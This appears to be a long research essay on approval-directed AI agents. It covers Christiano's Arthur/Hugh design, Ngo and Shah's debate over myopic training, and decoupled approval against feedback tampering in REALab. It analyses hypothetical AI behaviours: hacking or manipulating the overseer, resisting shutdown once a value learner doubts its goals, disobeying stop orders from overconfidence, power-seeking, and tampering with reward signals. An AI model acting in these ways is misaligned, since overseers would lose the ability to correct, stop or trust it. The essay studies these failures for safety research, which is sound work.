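This works because both Hughs prefer Y. The reader had a nastier case, an argument so powerful that reading it would give Hugh alien values and make him approve of whatever Arthur had done. Christiano set this up as a choice between doing nothing and hacking Hugh. With some illustrative numbers, the ratings are:

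| | Do nothing | Hack Hugh |
|---|---|---|
| Rating from Hugh as he is | 0.9 | 0 |
| Rating from Hugh after the hack | 0 | 1 |

The one-step AIXI compares 0.9 from an intact Hugh with 1 from a hacked one, and always hacks. Arthur first estimates the probability p that a hacked Hugh will be the one entering the scores. Its expected scores are then:

Do nothing: 0.9 × (1 − p) + 0 × p = 0.9(1 − p)

Hack Hugh: 0 × (1 − p) + 1 × p = p

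Hacking scores higher when p is above about 0.47, but p depends on what Arthur itself is about to do. If Arthur expects to behave well, it puts p near zero and behaves well, whereas if it expects to hack, it puts p near one, which gives hacking the higher score, and it hacks. Both expectations are self-fulfilling, and the decision rule doesn't determine which one Arthur will have. This is Christiano's caveat about self-prediction. He thought lower-level parts of the agent would have to settle the matter, and that it was hard to know what would happen.

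The 2014 sentence is therefore too strong, or at least needs a narrow reading. Arthur has no built-in reason to hack Hugh, but it can reason its way to one. Christiano thought two other measures gave more protection. One is to define the score as what Hugh would say if the action had not happened, which removes the bottom row of the table and p. Researchers later built training algorithms on a related idea. The other is to keep each action too small to contain an attack. The reader had pointed out a problem with this too, since a single command can start a network attack that runs for as long as necessary.

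Letting people enter scores for past actions can let outsiders influence what the agent does. Suppose Arthur controls the lock on the room where Hugh's terminal stands, and a burglar is waiting outside. Once inside, the burglar could enter a perfect score for "unlock the door at time T." If Arthur expects that score, unlocking the door at time T has the highest predicted rating, so Arthur unlocks it, and the burglar gets in only because Arthur expected the score.

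Christiano listed this kind of loop in the Arbital post, along with the possibility that Arthur comes to believe it is in a simulation whose controller wants to steer it. He considered most such exceptions obscure, but he thought the version that learns from examples was especially likely to have them. He wouldn't have used that version where the stakes were high.

### Taking a brain apart, and obeying an order

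An AI that is unsure what Hugh values could learn a great deal by dismantling his brain. Eliezer Yudkowsky raised this possibility about agents that try to learn human values, and Christiano discussed it in Arbital's post on abstract approval-direction. An approval-directed agent needs little deliberation to reject this plan, because even a crude model of Hugh predicts that he would rate it close to zero.

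Christiano's one exception was that Hugh might approve on reflection if he thought the AI had very good grounds for its confidence and the need was urgent enough. Christiano argued that the AI should do something so drastic under those conditions. An agent might also expect a reconstructed Hugh, delighted with how well it now serves him, to thank it afterwards. Those thanks don't count under the first objective, because the plan itself would have produced the Hugh who gives them.

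An order to shut down is a harder test, because Arthur may have a decent reason to think the order is a mistake. For comparison, Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* considers a value learner that thinks one of three utility functions, U₁, U₂ or U₃, is correct and that people's behavior reflects it. The AI is pursuing U₁ when its programmers start walking toward the off switch. It concludes that U₁ must be wrong and divides its belief equally between U₂ and U₃.

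Suppose a compromise between U₂ and U₃ would achieve 0.5 by the standard of either one. If the AI shuts down, the humans will go on to achieve 0.7 by whichever standard is correct. The AI prefers to shut down:

0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.7, against 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5

But the AI can also avoid the off switch, study people until it knows which function is correct, and then pursue that function for a value of, say, 0.95. With this option, it prefers to stay on, and an AI that foresees this will resist being switched off from the start. Its designers could try to make the correct function impossible to learn, but the AI trusted people only because their behavior revealed which function was correct, and it can learn the function from that same behavior.

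Resisting shutdown might be fine if the AI ended up with the right values. The concern on the Arbital page is that nobody knows how to write down a starting uncertainty that reliably leads to those values, and shutdown matters most when the AI is heading for the wrong ones.

Arthur avoids this trap because it counts what it might achieve by staying on only if Hugh would count it. Learning more about Hugh helps Arthur predict his verdict more accurately, but doesn't give it a separate standard that would justify overruling him. This seems to be an advantage over value learning.

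The approval score comes from a hypothetical Hugh who has thought for hours and knows what Arthur knows, while the real Hugh gives the order without that thought or knowledge. Suppose Arthur is halfway through moving some medical records when Hugh tells it to stop, and Arthur thinks stopping now will corrupt them. An informed Hugh might prefer a minute's delay. If he would give a justified delay 0.9, an unjustified one 0, and stopping at once 0.7, Arthur delays whenever it is more than about 78% sure that the delay is justified. If Arthur is overconfident, it can disobey a good order because it wrongly predicts that an informed Hugh would approve.

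Hugh can prevent this by rating every delay below 0.7, even one that would have saved the files. Arthur would then stop when told, perhaps with a quick warning, but some records would be corrupted. The decision rule doesn't make Hugh rate this way, so he has to decide that a dependable off switch matters more to him than the occasional helpful delay.

Arbital's *Hard problem of corrigibility* describes a more ambitious aim for corrigibility, the willingness to accept correction. The AI would see itself as its programmers do, as an incomplete system that may contain errors and that outsiders are right to fix. Christiano conceded that approval-direction does little to explain how a machine could reason with that self-doubt. Approval-direction gets cautious behavior by leaving the problem to the overseer.

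### Pride as a human example

Demski's analogy describes what an agent in case (d) would do, but it isn't evidence that such an agent can exist. Byrnes thinks human pride is some evidence that one can. In his example of the admired friend, a man called Alex stands for the AI, and the friend he admires, another Hugh, stands for its overseer.

Byrnes proposes that human brains have an innate drive, which he calls Approval Reward. For example, when Alex thinks of himself as honest, he feels proud, which is immediately pleasurable. He would also love Hugh to praise him. He could win that praise later with a trick, but when he thinks of the plan, he imagines Hugh objecting, and it immediately feels bad.

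Alex thus imagines Hugh when he evaluates his plans, as in case (d). Byrnes had already argued that ordinary human desires resemble case (b), since many people would refuse to wirehead. He claims only that imagining Hugh discourages Alex from deceiving him, and accepts that Alex may do so anyway if other motives are stronger.

One commenter suggested that Alex might be honest to preserve long-term cooperation, since Hugh would become an enemy if he found out he had been tricked. Alex would then be a far-sighted example of the second objective, acting to protect Hugh's future approval. Byrnes's best evidence against this is that some people live up to their self-image when they are confident nobody will ever find out, and some do so even when they expect the people they care about most to despise them for it. This evidence comes from everyday observation rather than an experiment, but the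 behavior is hard to explain as an attempt to win praise later. Even occasional cases would show that a brain can work this way.

Byrnes leaves two problems open, which correspond to the two that Demski raised. The first is that the learned substitute for Hugh, which judges plans because no person could keep up, may come to disagree with him. Byrnes estimates that someone going about their day considers several plans a second, or millions a year, and that AI labor on a useful scale would take many person-years. The substitute would therefore have to make billions or trillions of evaluations, of plans expressed in terms of the AI's own model of the world, which people mostly can't read. If it misjudged one plan in a million, it would make a million mistakes in a trillion evaluations.

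Alex has this problem on a small scale. Byrnes notes that Alex's pride depends on what he believes Hugh values, and Hugh may not live up to that belief. The AI could also learn to want approval from the wrong party. A commenter asked what would happen if a group of AI copies came to seek the group's approval instead of human approval, and the group's values then drifted.

The second problem is that the substitute shares Hugh's ignorance, so it can't judge an idea that Hugh doesn't have, like the invented nanotechnology concept in Byrnes's earlier example. This is less of a problem in case (c), because Hugh is outside the AI and can wait to see whether the new device works, while the substitute inside the planner has to judge the idea before anyone tries it.

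A reader asked whether people have the same problem. Perhaps the cleverest people choose mathematics over philosophy and long-range strategy because others can check their work more easily. If so, the reader argued, the human example doesn't show that the problem can be solved, though a solution found for AI might also help human philosophers.

Byrnes replied that he was making a narrower point: someone might admire Jesus, or a cartoon character, and try to act in ways that figure would approve of while working on string theory. Neither figure could assess a string theory paper, and Byrnes agreed that neither is supervising anyone. This limits how much pride can help with the second problem, because an imagined Hugh may keep a physicist from faking data but can't help the physicist choose between two equations.

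The reader couldn't think of anyone in philosophy or strategy whose main motive was the approval of fictional or historical figures. Byrnes wanted to know what a brain is capable of, not what people "mainly" do. The reader also suspected that some people do good partly because their intelligence is limited. If a designer made an AI safe by limiting it in the same way, someone else would copy the design and remove the limit.

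The reader also asked what would correct an imagined overseer whose approval had drifted away from what is actually good, since no real person is there to object. Byrnes didn't offer an answer. He said his post contained no plan for making AI safe, and that he studies human motives the way the Wright brothers studied soaring birds, to learn principles for a machine that might not resemble the original.

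## Whether every approval score is a goal in disguise

Arthur takes the action with the highest approval score, and a number that an agent maximizes sounds a lot like a goal. In 2020, Richard Ngo formalized this suspicion in an argument against myopic training. He showed how to convert any set of approval scores into a reward that would lead an ordinary far-sighted agent to make the same choices.

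His argument has four steps:

1. Myopic training never passes credit back from later rewards to earlier actions. To teach an agent anything useful, Hugh's score for an action has to include an estimate of how the action will turn out many steps later.
2. Suppose some reward R captures what Hugh wants, and he makes these estimates perfectly. His score for an action is then its optimal long-run value, meaning the return the agent would get by taking that action now and choosing as well as possible afterward.
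3. An ordinary agent trained on R also has to work out long-run values to choose well. Both kinds of training therefore favor the same actions, and the same ability to plan helps an agent succeed at either.
4. The conversion also works in reverse. Whatever scores Hugh gives, they are the optimal long-run values for some reward.

Ngo concluded that myopic training does not by itself do anything to prevent dangerous long-term plans. He distinguished myopic training from myopic thinking, which he believed either myopic or non-myopic training could produce.

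### The formula and a worked example

Step 4 rests on a standard equation in reinforcement learning. The optimal long-run value of an action, Q(s,a), is the reward the action earns now plus the discounted value of the best action available next:

Q(s,a) = E[R(s,a,s′) + γ max Q(s′,a′)]

Here s′ is the situation that follows, a′ stands for any action available there, and E averages over the situations that might follow. To find a reward for which Hugh's scores are the long-run values, put A in place of Q and solve for R:

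R(s,a,s′) = A(s,a) − γ max A(s′,a′)

With this reward, the bracketed part of the equation equals A(s,a) whichever situation follows, so A satisfies the equation. If γ is below 1 and the scores have a finite range, only one function can satisfy it, so A is the optimal long-run value function for R.

Adding up the rewards makes the result less mysterious. At each step, the agent earns the score of the action it takes and pays, in advance, for the best score available at the next step. Most of the terms cancel, and the return comes to:

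score of the first action − γ × (shortfall of the second action) − γ² × (shortfall of the third action) − …

An action's shortfall is the gap between its score and the best score available in that situation. A shortfall can't be negative, so the agent does best by taking the top-rated action every time, which is Arthur's original rule.

Suppose Arthur maintains a program that either works or has a bug. Arthur can choose between two actions in each situation, and γ is 0.9.

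| Situation | Action | What follows | Hugh's score | Derived reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bug | Fix it | Works | 0.9 | 0.9 − 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 |
| Bug | Leave it | Bug | 0.3 | 0.3 − 0.9 × 0.9 = −0.51 |
| Works | Leave it alone | Works | 0.5 | 0.5 − 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.05 |
| Works | Tinker | Bug | 0.2 | 0.2 − 0.9 × 0.9 = −0.61 |

Now forget Hugh's scores and let a far-sighted agent pursue the derived reward. Leaving a working program alone forever is worth 0.05 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …) = 0.5. The other three long-run values follow from that:

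- Fix the bug, then leave the program alone: 0.45 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.9
- Leave the bug for one step, then fix it: −0.51 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.3
- Tinker, then fix the bug: −0.61 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.2

All four values match Hugh's scores, so the far-sighted agent makes the same choices as Arthur.

Without the subtraction in the formula, the agent would add up Hugh's raw scores. Leaving a working program alone would then be worth 0.5 × 10 = 5, while breaking and repairing it in turn would be worth about 5.3, so the agent would do that forever, collecting 0.9 for each repair. Ngo's result therefore means that people can turn approval scores into rewards by a particular correction, not that the scores are already rewards.

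### What the argument assumes

Ngo acknowledged that the equivalence holds only if the agent can't influence the scores, and that the two kinds of training can differ sharply when an agent can tamper with its feedback.

The formula also requires someone to find the best score available in the next situation. That is easy with two actions, but an agent writing an email can choose among more texts than anyone could list. Ngo acknowledged this difficulty, but he expected that people who could produce good approval scores could also produce a reward very close to the right one.

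Converting approval scores into a reward seems strange even where it is easy. Shah pointed out that Hugh's scores already identify which actions deserve credit, so an agent trained on the derived reward has to work that out again. Ngo agreed that myopic training would do better than training on a merely converted reward. But he thought far-sighted training would do better once overseers could correct their earlier judgments by adding rewards after seeing results.

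The last assumption is that the approval scores are exactly right, and most of the dispute between Ngo and Shah was about what happens when they aren't.

### Small errors, boats and berries

Shah accepted that perfect approval can be converted into perfect reward. He still defended approval, arguing that people make mistakes, and that a small mistake in a reward can favor a catastrophe, while a small mistake in approval probably won't.

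A small error in a reward could affect an agent's behavior much more than an equal error in an approval score. Suppose a designer sets the reward for one harmless action 0.02 too high, and the agent can repeat that action forever. At γ = 0.99, the error adds up to 0.02 × 100 = 2, twice the full range of Hugh's scale. The agent might then take an action Hugh rates at 0 to reach the place where it can collect the extra reward. But an error of 0.02 in one of Hugh's approval scores can only change Arthur's choice in that one situation, and only if another action there scores within 0.02 of the best.

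Shah went beyond this arithmetic and argued that most simple rewards give an agent reasons to gather resources and avoid shutdown, while approval seldom does unless the overseer judges such actions right. Ngo objected to measuring an error by how many scores it affects. A single mistaken belief of Hugh's is a small error in the process that produces the scores, but it can distort thousands of them.

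Shah used the example of the boat-racing agent that went in circles. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) traces the circling to a reward for hitting targets along the course, which the agent could hit repeatedly. Shah said a person judging each action would never have approved of the circling. But he conceded that a person giving rewards by hand would probably have stopped it too, so his claim became that people are better at giving approval than at giving rewards.

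Ngo answered with the example of an agent that collects berries. If the agent earns a point for every berry, it has a reason to acquire land and money and to protect itself from anyone who might switch it off. The reward could be replaced with an overseer who approves of each action to the extent that he expects it to lead to more berries. If his predictions are accurate, he will approve of the same power-seeking steps.

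Shah replied that an overseer who saw the agent trying to take over the world to get berries would disapprove, and the agent would stop. Ngo said an overseer who could notice this could just as well give the agent a low reward. This seems right, provided somebody is watching. Ngo accepted that myopic training forces people to keep watching, since the agent learns nothing without their scores, but he doubted that anyone would pay for so much supervision just to stay attentive.

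By the end, they agreed that their disagreement was about whether people can judge an action without estimating its consequences. Ngo thought an overseer could rate an agent's new strategies only by predicting their results, which amounts to working out long-run values in his head.

Shah thought people mostly act on habits and rules of thumb, and predict consequences when they meet something new. His example was killing one person to give their organs to five others. Most people reject the idea at once, and Shah doubted that they compare outcomes first. He conceded that an overseer less intelligent than the agent would probably have to judge actions by their consequences.

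The organ example suggests that the answer depends on the task. Hugh can reject a theft or a forgery without tracing its effects, but he probably couldn't rate two rocket engine designs without asking which is more likely to fly. He could combine these approaches by ruling out some kinds of action and ranking the rest by their expected results. The berry agent would then be unable to steal land but would still have a reason to buy it.

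### How people rate actions in experiments

To support his claim about approval, Shah pointed to a study of how people train agents, *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017). MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues asked online participants to train a virtual dog to reach a yellow tile quickly without crossing any green ones. Each participant first learned that their dog was "bad," "alright" or "good" at the task, and for two rounds the dog behaved that way. In the third round, every dog took the same route, which avoided the green tiles but wasn't the shortest.

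Participants rated each step from −50 (a mild electric shock) to 50 (praise and treats). The first step of the third round averaged 9.8 if the dog had been bad until then, −18.3 if it had been alright and −10.8 if it had been good. MacGlashan and colleagues take this as evidence that feedback is a comment on the learner's behavior and that people adjust it to what the learner has been doing.

That helps Shah, because a comment on behavior is closer to approval than to reward. But it is also a problem for both sides, because Ngo's formula and Arthur's rule each assume that an action in a given situation has one fixed score. An older system called TAMER worked much like Arthur. It learned to predict a trainer's feedback and took the action with the highest predicted score. Trainers tend to praise a behavior less once the learner has mastered it, and in a test on a robot, this caused TAMER to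 unlearn what it had been taught. Hugh could avoid the problem by giving an action the same score however well Arthur has learned it, but these results suggest that people don't do so naturally.

In *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) argue that when people compare short clips of an agent's behavior, as they did in the 2017 Atari work, they prefer the clip with less regret. Regret measures how far the agent's decisions fall short of the best ones available. Researchers usually assume that people prefer the clip with more reward. In the paper's example, an agent loses a point for every step it takes before reaching a goal. One clip shows two steps toward the goal and the other shows two steps away. The agent loses two points in both, so a person who judged by reward would have no preference, but most people would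 presumably choose the clip where the agent gets closer.

If people do choose this way, a system learns from their choices roughly a score for actions, in which the best action in every situation gets 0 and the others get less. The term that Ngo's formula subtracts is then always zero, so the derived reward is the score itself. In the bug example, fixing the bug and leaving the working program alone would both score 0, leaving the bug would score −0.6 and tinkering would score −0.3. An agent that adds up these numbers has no reason to break the program.

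In practice, the learned scores contain errors, and the best action in some situation may score slightly above zero. If the agent can keep returning to that situation, it can collect the surplus each time. Knox and colleagues therefore recommend taking the action with the highest learned score, without adding up scores over time. Arthur's rule has the same form, though they arrived at it from a theory of human preferences rather than from worries about powerful AI.

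Marklund and colleagues prove that an agent can do very badly if people's estimates of long-run value get into its reward. In their example, an agent spends most of its time in an ordinary situation worth nothing. It can move to a stepping stone, where it loses 1 at every step, and from there to a large prize. After the prize it returns to the ordinary situation for a long time. People value the stepping stone because it leads to the prize. If the reward includes even a small, fixed share of this value, and the prize is large enough and hard enough to revisit, the agent will stay on the stepping stone forever, which is the worst possible policy under the original reward.

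Something similar happened in the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, where an agent trained on a learned reward climbed a ladder toward a key and then stayed on the top rung. Marklund and colleagues suggest that an agent rewarded for steps toward shutting itself down might likewise keep itself running so that it can take more of those steps. An accurate approval score would not cause this problem for Arthur, because he compares only the actions available now and would see that Hugh rates moving on above staying put.

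These studies support Shah's view that people's feedback tends to be about actions, and that an agent is safer following this feedback one step at a time than accumulating it. They don't show that people ignore consequences when they judge actions. Regret is defined by long-run results, and someone who prefers the agent walking toward the goal has probably noticed that it will get there sooner.

### Is the derived reward a goal?

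Every approval function is the optimal value function of some reward, but we can infer little about goals from that unless having a reward in this sense is unusual. Shah had already argued that it isn't, in response to what AI safety researchers call coherence arguments. An agent that prefers apples to bananas, bananas to cherries and cherries to apples will pay a penny for each swap, and after three swaps it will have the fruit it started with and three cents less. Theorems in decision theory show that an agent with consistent preferences acts as if it maximizes the expected value of some utility function, and some people concluded from this that any sufficiently intelligent AI would pursue a goal.

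Shah's counterexample was a robot that just twitches. Suppose a utility function gives 1 whenever the robot does what its program makes it do, and 0 otherwise. The robot maximizes this function perfectly, and nobody can exploit it, yet it isn't pursuing anything in the ordinary sense. *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?*, from AI Impacts, likewise concludes that coherence is consistent with any behavior and so doesn't logically require goals.

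A participant in the debate over Ngo's argument applied the same reasoning to approval. If a computer assigns every action a random score and the agent takes the action with the highest one, Ngo's formula still produces a reward that the agent maximizes, yet nobody would expect this agent to seize power. The formula alone therefore can't show that approval-directed agents are dangerous. The argument also needs facts about how the overseer arrives at the scores. Those come from Step 1, the claim that useful scores must estimate long-run results. If that claim is true, the berry example provides most of the support for the conclusion, and the formula adds little.

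It also matters what the reward depends on. Suppose Arthur can fix the bug using its own access or a colleague's stolen password, and the repaired program is identical either way. Hugh might rate these actions 0.9 and 0.1. Ngo's formula can reproduce both ratings because its reward can depend on the action. A reward that depends only on the state of the program would be the same for both. People who worry about an AI with a goal usually have in mind a fairly simple preference about how the world ends up, and Hugh's ratings needn't amount to one.

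Shah (2019) suggested in *AI safety without goal-directed behavior* that if an AI doesn't have to be built to optimize a utility function, people might be able to design one without the risk of getting that function slightly wrong. He didn't claim to know how to build such a system, and he expected economic pressure to favor goal-directed systems by default.

In the discussion below the post, Steven Byrnes compared an AI whose goal is to help a person achieve her goals with one whose goal is to make a race car go faster. Both have to study something to serve it, and he couldn't see a fundamental difference between them. But he thought they differed in a way that is very important in practice, because the helper doesn't seem to have the usual reasons to gather resources and resist correction. Shah basically agreed. On this view, whether an AI has those reasons matters more than whether we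 say it has a goal.

An agent that starts with only weak goals may become more goal-directed. Katja Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, argued that coherence acts as a pressure in this direction. A creature that twitches because of conflicting urges about outcomes could get more of what it wants by resolving the conflicts, so it might come to pursue those outcomes more systematically. She was unsure how strong the pressure is, and thought it probably vanishes for systems with no goals at all. Shah accepted the reasoning but thought it didn't explain why an intelligent system would have even weak goals to begin with.

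Grace's pressure has little effect on Arthur if no part of Arthur has preferences about outcomes apart from Hugh's ratings. But Hugh has conflicting preferences, and if Arthur helps him notice the conflicts, his ratings could become more consistent, and perhaps more like the pursuit of a single goal.

In a comment on Grace's post, Ngo also expressed doubts about utility functions. He compared them to the health points of a video game character. Players can prove theorems about health points, and the idea is clearly related to health, but a doctor who tried to design an artificial liver with as many health points as possible would make no progress. He thought nobody yet knew what it means for a real system to maximize expected utility. It is therefore reasonable to read his equivalence as a claim about which behavior training rewards, which leaves open what the resulting agent wants.

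### Measuring goal-directedness

If every behavior maximizes some reward, a useful measure has to ask for more than the existence of one. Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, a project that Ngo mentored, ask how typical a policy is of agents trained to do well on a reward. Their measure compares two ways of producing a policy. One is to pick a reward at random and find a policy that does nearly as well as possible on it. The other is to pick a policy at random. The goal-directedness of a policy is the ratio of the two probabilities:

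G = P(policy, if chosen for a random reward) / P(policy, if chosen at random)

Nobody can calculate these probabilities for a large system, so Xu and Rivera train a classifier to estimate where a policy came from. If the training data contains equal numbers of both kinds of policy and the classifier gives an 80% probability that a policy came from a reward, G is 0.8/0.2 = 4. A stricter version uses sparse rewards, which are close to zero almost everywhere, because an agent has to look further ahead to find them.

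They tested the idea on 10,000 small random worlds, each with ten states and four actions. The most informative clue was how often a policy stayed where it was. Policies rated more goal-directed stayed put less often and moved to states that kept more options open, which fits earlier theoretical work on power-seeking. By this standard, the twitching robot can have a utility function and still score low for goal-directedness.

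The same clue would separate two approval-directed agents that follow the same rule, because how goal-directed an agent looks depends largely on what its overseer approves of. If Hugh rates leaving a working program alone above everything else, Arthur will fix the bug and stay put, which looks less goal-directed. An agent whose overseer rates every new server and password highly will look much more goal-directed.

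Xu and Rivera also fine-tuned a 2023 language model, LLaMA-2-7B, on math problems. Some versions learned from every token (a word or piece of a word) in a solution, and others from only one or ten randomly chosen tokens. A classifier that read the models' internal activity could tell these versions apart, even when they had trained on a different set of math problems. This is weak evidence about goals, because the classifier detected how many tokens per solution a model had learned from, and learning from only one doesn't obviously make a model plan further ahead. Xu and Rivera call their results preliminary, and they note that another method, which estimates the probability that a system is an "agent" rather than a "device," had only been tried in small grid worlds.

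### Is taking the top score still maximization?

A simpler objection is that Arthur searches for the action with the highest score, and that kind of search is what people feared about goal-directed agents. Issa Rice's *Possibility of act-based agents* collects similar remarks from skeptics. One says the hope is that Arthur won't look for ways around its overseer, because the overseer disapproves of looking. The same skeptic argues that until someone writes down the mathematics that replaces "take the highest score," the design may reduce to the same maximization with the same problems. Another complains that predicting Hugh with a model of humans only moves the unsolved problems into the model.

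Rice also quotes a comment by Wei Dai on Shah's 2019 post. Dai found corrigible agents, which accept correction, more confusing to think about than goal-directed ones. This was partly because goal-directed agents already had a body of theory, while nobody knew whether a theory of corrigibility was possible. Shah agreed that this was an advantage of goal-directed designs, but he was more willing to settle for an adequate solution without a formal theory.

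Christiano's answer, as Rice summarizes it, was to use approval-direction inside the agent as well. If Arthur is drafting a reply to a complaint, one of its components might search through thousands of phrasings. If Hugh rates only the finished reply, the search may turn up a sentence that scores well because he misreads it. If he also rates what the component should look at next, then "look for sentences Hugh will misread" is an action he rates, and he will give it a very low score. Arthur would still be maximizing, but each choice would be smaller and easier for Hugh to judge. Whether this solves the problem depends on how well he can judge thousands of steps whose purpose may not be obvious.

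Christiano also relied on Arthur comparing single actions rather than whole sequences. A harmful plan with five steps goes through only if Hugh gives each step the top score. If he had an independent 10% chance of making that mistake at each step, the plan would go through once in 100,000 attempts.

Ngo rejected a version of this argument from the participant who had raised random scores, who suggested that many nearly independent judgments would have to agree before approval produced a dangerous policy. Ngo said the judgments aren't independent, because the overseer rates every action by whether he expects it to lead to the same result. If one false belief makes Hugh approve of the first step, it will probably make him approve of the other four, so the chance of the whole plan going through stays close to 10%.

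The protection also depends on how much counts as one action. Rice notes that Christiano sometimes treated something as broad as "help me stay in control" as a single action. If Hugh gives an action that broad a single approval score, Arthur chooses all the smaller steps by itself.

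## Training on approval when the agent can tamper with the feedback

Ngo's conversion of approval scores into rewards works only if the agent can't influence the scores. Many agents could, because their scores may depend on a person's mood or pass through a keyboard or database before training uses them. Uesato, Kumar, Ngo and colleagues (2020) asked how to train an agent that can affect everything it learns from, in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*. Their example is a personal assistant that learns from its user's reported satisfaction. It might raise that satisfaction by becoming more useful, or by nudging the user toward simpler tastes and more generous ratings.

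### Scores that pass through the world

Uesato and colleagues call this a corrupt-feedback decision problem. Each step goes like this:

1. In situation s, Arthur takes an action a and names an action k for Hugh to rate. These may be the same action.
2. Hugh's true score for the named action is A(s,k).
3. Arthur's action changes the situation to s′.
4. Arthur receives the score c(s′, k, A(s,k)). The corruption function c describes whatever the new situation does to the score on its way to Arthur.

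The designers judge Arthur by the true reward for the task, which Arthur never sees.

If c can be anything, Arthur can't learn. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a house robot that gets the maximum reward by standing in the shower, because the water short-circuits its sensor. Even if the robot suspects the shower reading, it can't rule out that this reading is correct and that the ones it gets for baking cakes are false.

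Their proof pairs every possible world with one in which each true reward r becomes 1 − r and the corruption differs so that the robot's readings stay the same. The robot behaves identically in both worlds, so it loses in one whatever it gains in the other. No agent's worst-case regret can therefore be less than half that of the worst possible agent.

Uesato and colleagues therefore assume a simple kind of corruption, which shifts every score in a situation by the same amount:

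score received = A(s,k) + c(s′)

The shift c(s′) depends on where Arthur's action led, not on which action Hugh was rating. A button that adds 10 to every score fits this assumption, but one that replaces every score with 10 doesn't, because it removes the differences between actions.

### Rating afterward, beforehand, or separately

The obvious way to train on approval is to rate each action after the agent takes it. Arthur's action can then affect the score he receives from Hugh for that action. If Arthur presses the button, this adds 10 to the score for pressing it, and training makes pressing more likely.

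Older systems worked in this order. Uesato and colleagues credit two of them, TAMER (2008) and COACH (2015), with showing that people can train agents on approval in practice. TAMER's trainers were supposed to consider an action's long-term effects, and the original version learned with γ = 0, as *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes. The system depends heavily on the trainer's foresight: in a small grid world, *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (2021) found that TAMER did poorly when it received ordinary rewards instead. COACH learned from people's corrections to its actions. (The algorithm that MacGlashan and colleagues published in 2017 has the same name.)

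Arthur could instead send Hugh a description of each action it proposes, and act only after Hugh has scored it. Pressing the button then can't improve its own score, because Hugh has already given that score. Hugh can also forbid any proposal he rates too low. But Arthur has to wait for him at every step. Uesato and colleagues call this scheme impractical and use it mainly to explain their own method. Christiano's 2016 design on Arbital would have eased the burden by sending a person only a small share of the proposals.

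Decoupled approval gives much of the same protection without the wait. The system draws two actions from Arthur's policy. Arthur carries out one, Hugh rates the other, and training adjusts the probability of the action Hugh rated. Arthur may still press the button before Hugh's score arrives, which adds 10 to it, but the 10 is no more likely to go to one action than to another. This comes close to Christiano's suggestion of scoring an action as if it had not happened.

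### Why the corruption cancels

The main algorithm is a policy gradient method, which means that it adjusts the policy's parameters, θ, directly. At each step it does the following:

1. Observe the situation s.
2. Draw an action a to take and an action k to rate, independently, from the same policy π.
3. Take action a and receive the score A(s,k) + c(s′).
4. Change θ by α × (score received) × ∇ log π(k|s).

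The term ∇ log π(k|s) is the direction in which to change the parameters to make action k more likely, and α sets the size of the step. A high score therefore moves the policy a long way toward k. Averaged over both draws, the change in θ is α times

E[A(s,k) ∇ log π(k|s)] + E[c(s′) ∇ log π(k|s)]

The left-hand term is what Arthur would learn from secure feedback. In the right-hand term, s′ depends on the action taken, which has no connection to the action rated once the situation and policy are fixed. The average of the product is therefore the product of the averages:

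E[c(s′)] × E[∇ log π(k|s)]

The second factor is zero. Probabilities always add up to 1, so making some actions more likely makes others less likely by the same total:

E[∇ log π(k|s)] = Σ π(k|s) ∇ log π(k|s) = Σ ∇π(k|s) = ∇1 = 0

The corruption drops out, however large it is. But if Hugh rates the action Arthur has just taken, a and k are the same, so the average doesn't split into two factors and the corruption remains.

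Suppose Arthur can either work, which Hugh scores at 1, or press the button, which he scores at 0. Pressing adds 10 to the score Arthur receives. Arthur currently chooses each action half the time.

| Arthur does | Hugh rates | Score received |
|---|---|---|
| Work | Work | 1 |
| Work | Press | 0 |
| Press | Work | 11 |
| Press | Press | 10 |

When Hugh rates the action Arthur took, only the top and bottom rows occur, so pressing scores 10 and working scores 1. With decoupled approval, all four rows are equally common. Working then averages (1 + 11)/2 = 6 and pressing averages (0 + 10)/2 = 5, so working leads by 1, as it does in Hugh's true scores. If the button added 1,000 instead of 10, the averages would be 501 and 500, and working would still lead by 1.

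These are averages, and any single update can be badly wrong. The update in the bottom row, taken alone, pushes Arthur strongly toward pressing. The larger the corruption, the more updates it takes before their average reliably reflects a true difference of 1.

Decoupling also doesn't teach Arthur that pressing is wrong. Arthur stops pressing because Hugh rates working higher than pressing. If Hugh rated the two equally, training would on average make neither more likely.

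Independent draws were not enough for Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of each action's score. Over a long training run, Arthur mostly presses in some periods and mostly works in others. Most of Hugh's ratings are of pressing in the first kind of period, when many ratings carry the extra 10, and of working in the second, when few do. The running estimates combine ratings from both kinds of period, so they credit pressing with the extra 10. Uesato and colleagues fixed this by making each update larger when the policy was less likely to choose that action for rating.

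Each method was run 100 times on the two-action example, starting from random estimates. A run counted as a success if the method favored the desired action on more than 80% of the steps. Corrected Q-learning succeeded in 98% of runs, decoupled policy gradients in 95%, uncorrected decoupled Q-learning in 15%, and Q-learning without decoupling in none. In a further test on 1,000 randomly generated worlds, decoupled policy gradients reached at least 80% of the approver's own return in every world, while policy gradients without decoupling did so in 35% of them.

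### The Unlock Door experiment

The larger experiments used *REALab*, a 3D simulator that Kumar, Uesato and colleagues (2020) built so that an agent could physically tamper with its feedback. The simulator stores each score as the distance between two blocks in the room, which the agent can push, carry or throw like any other object. Moving one block falsifies the next reading, and moving the other falsifies every later reading.

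In the Unlock Door task, small apples are worth 1 each, and a large apple behind a locked door is worth 10. Standing on a sensor opens the door. Taking the large apple ends the episode, so the best plan is to collect the small apples first.

The approval scores came from a neural network, not a human. The network had already learned the task from secure rewards, and this simulated approver had no penalty for tampering. The approval agents trained for about 100 million steps, with two random seeds per method. Uesato and colleagues counted an episode as tampering if the score the agent received ever differed from the true score by more than 10.

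| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Mean return |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary rewards, secure feedback | 6% | 14.8 |
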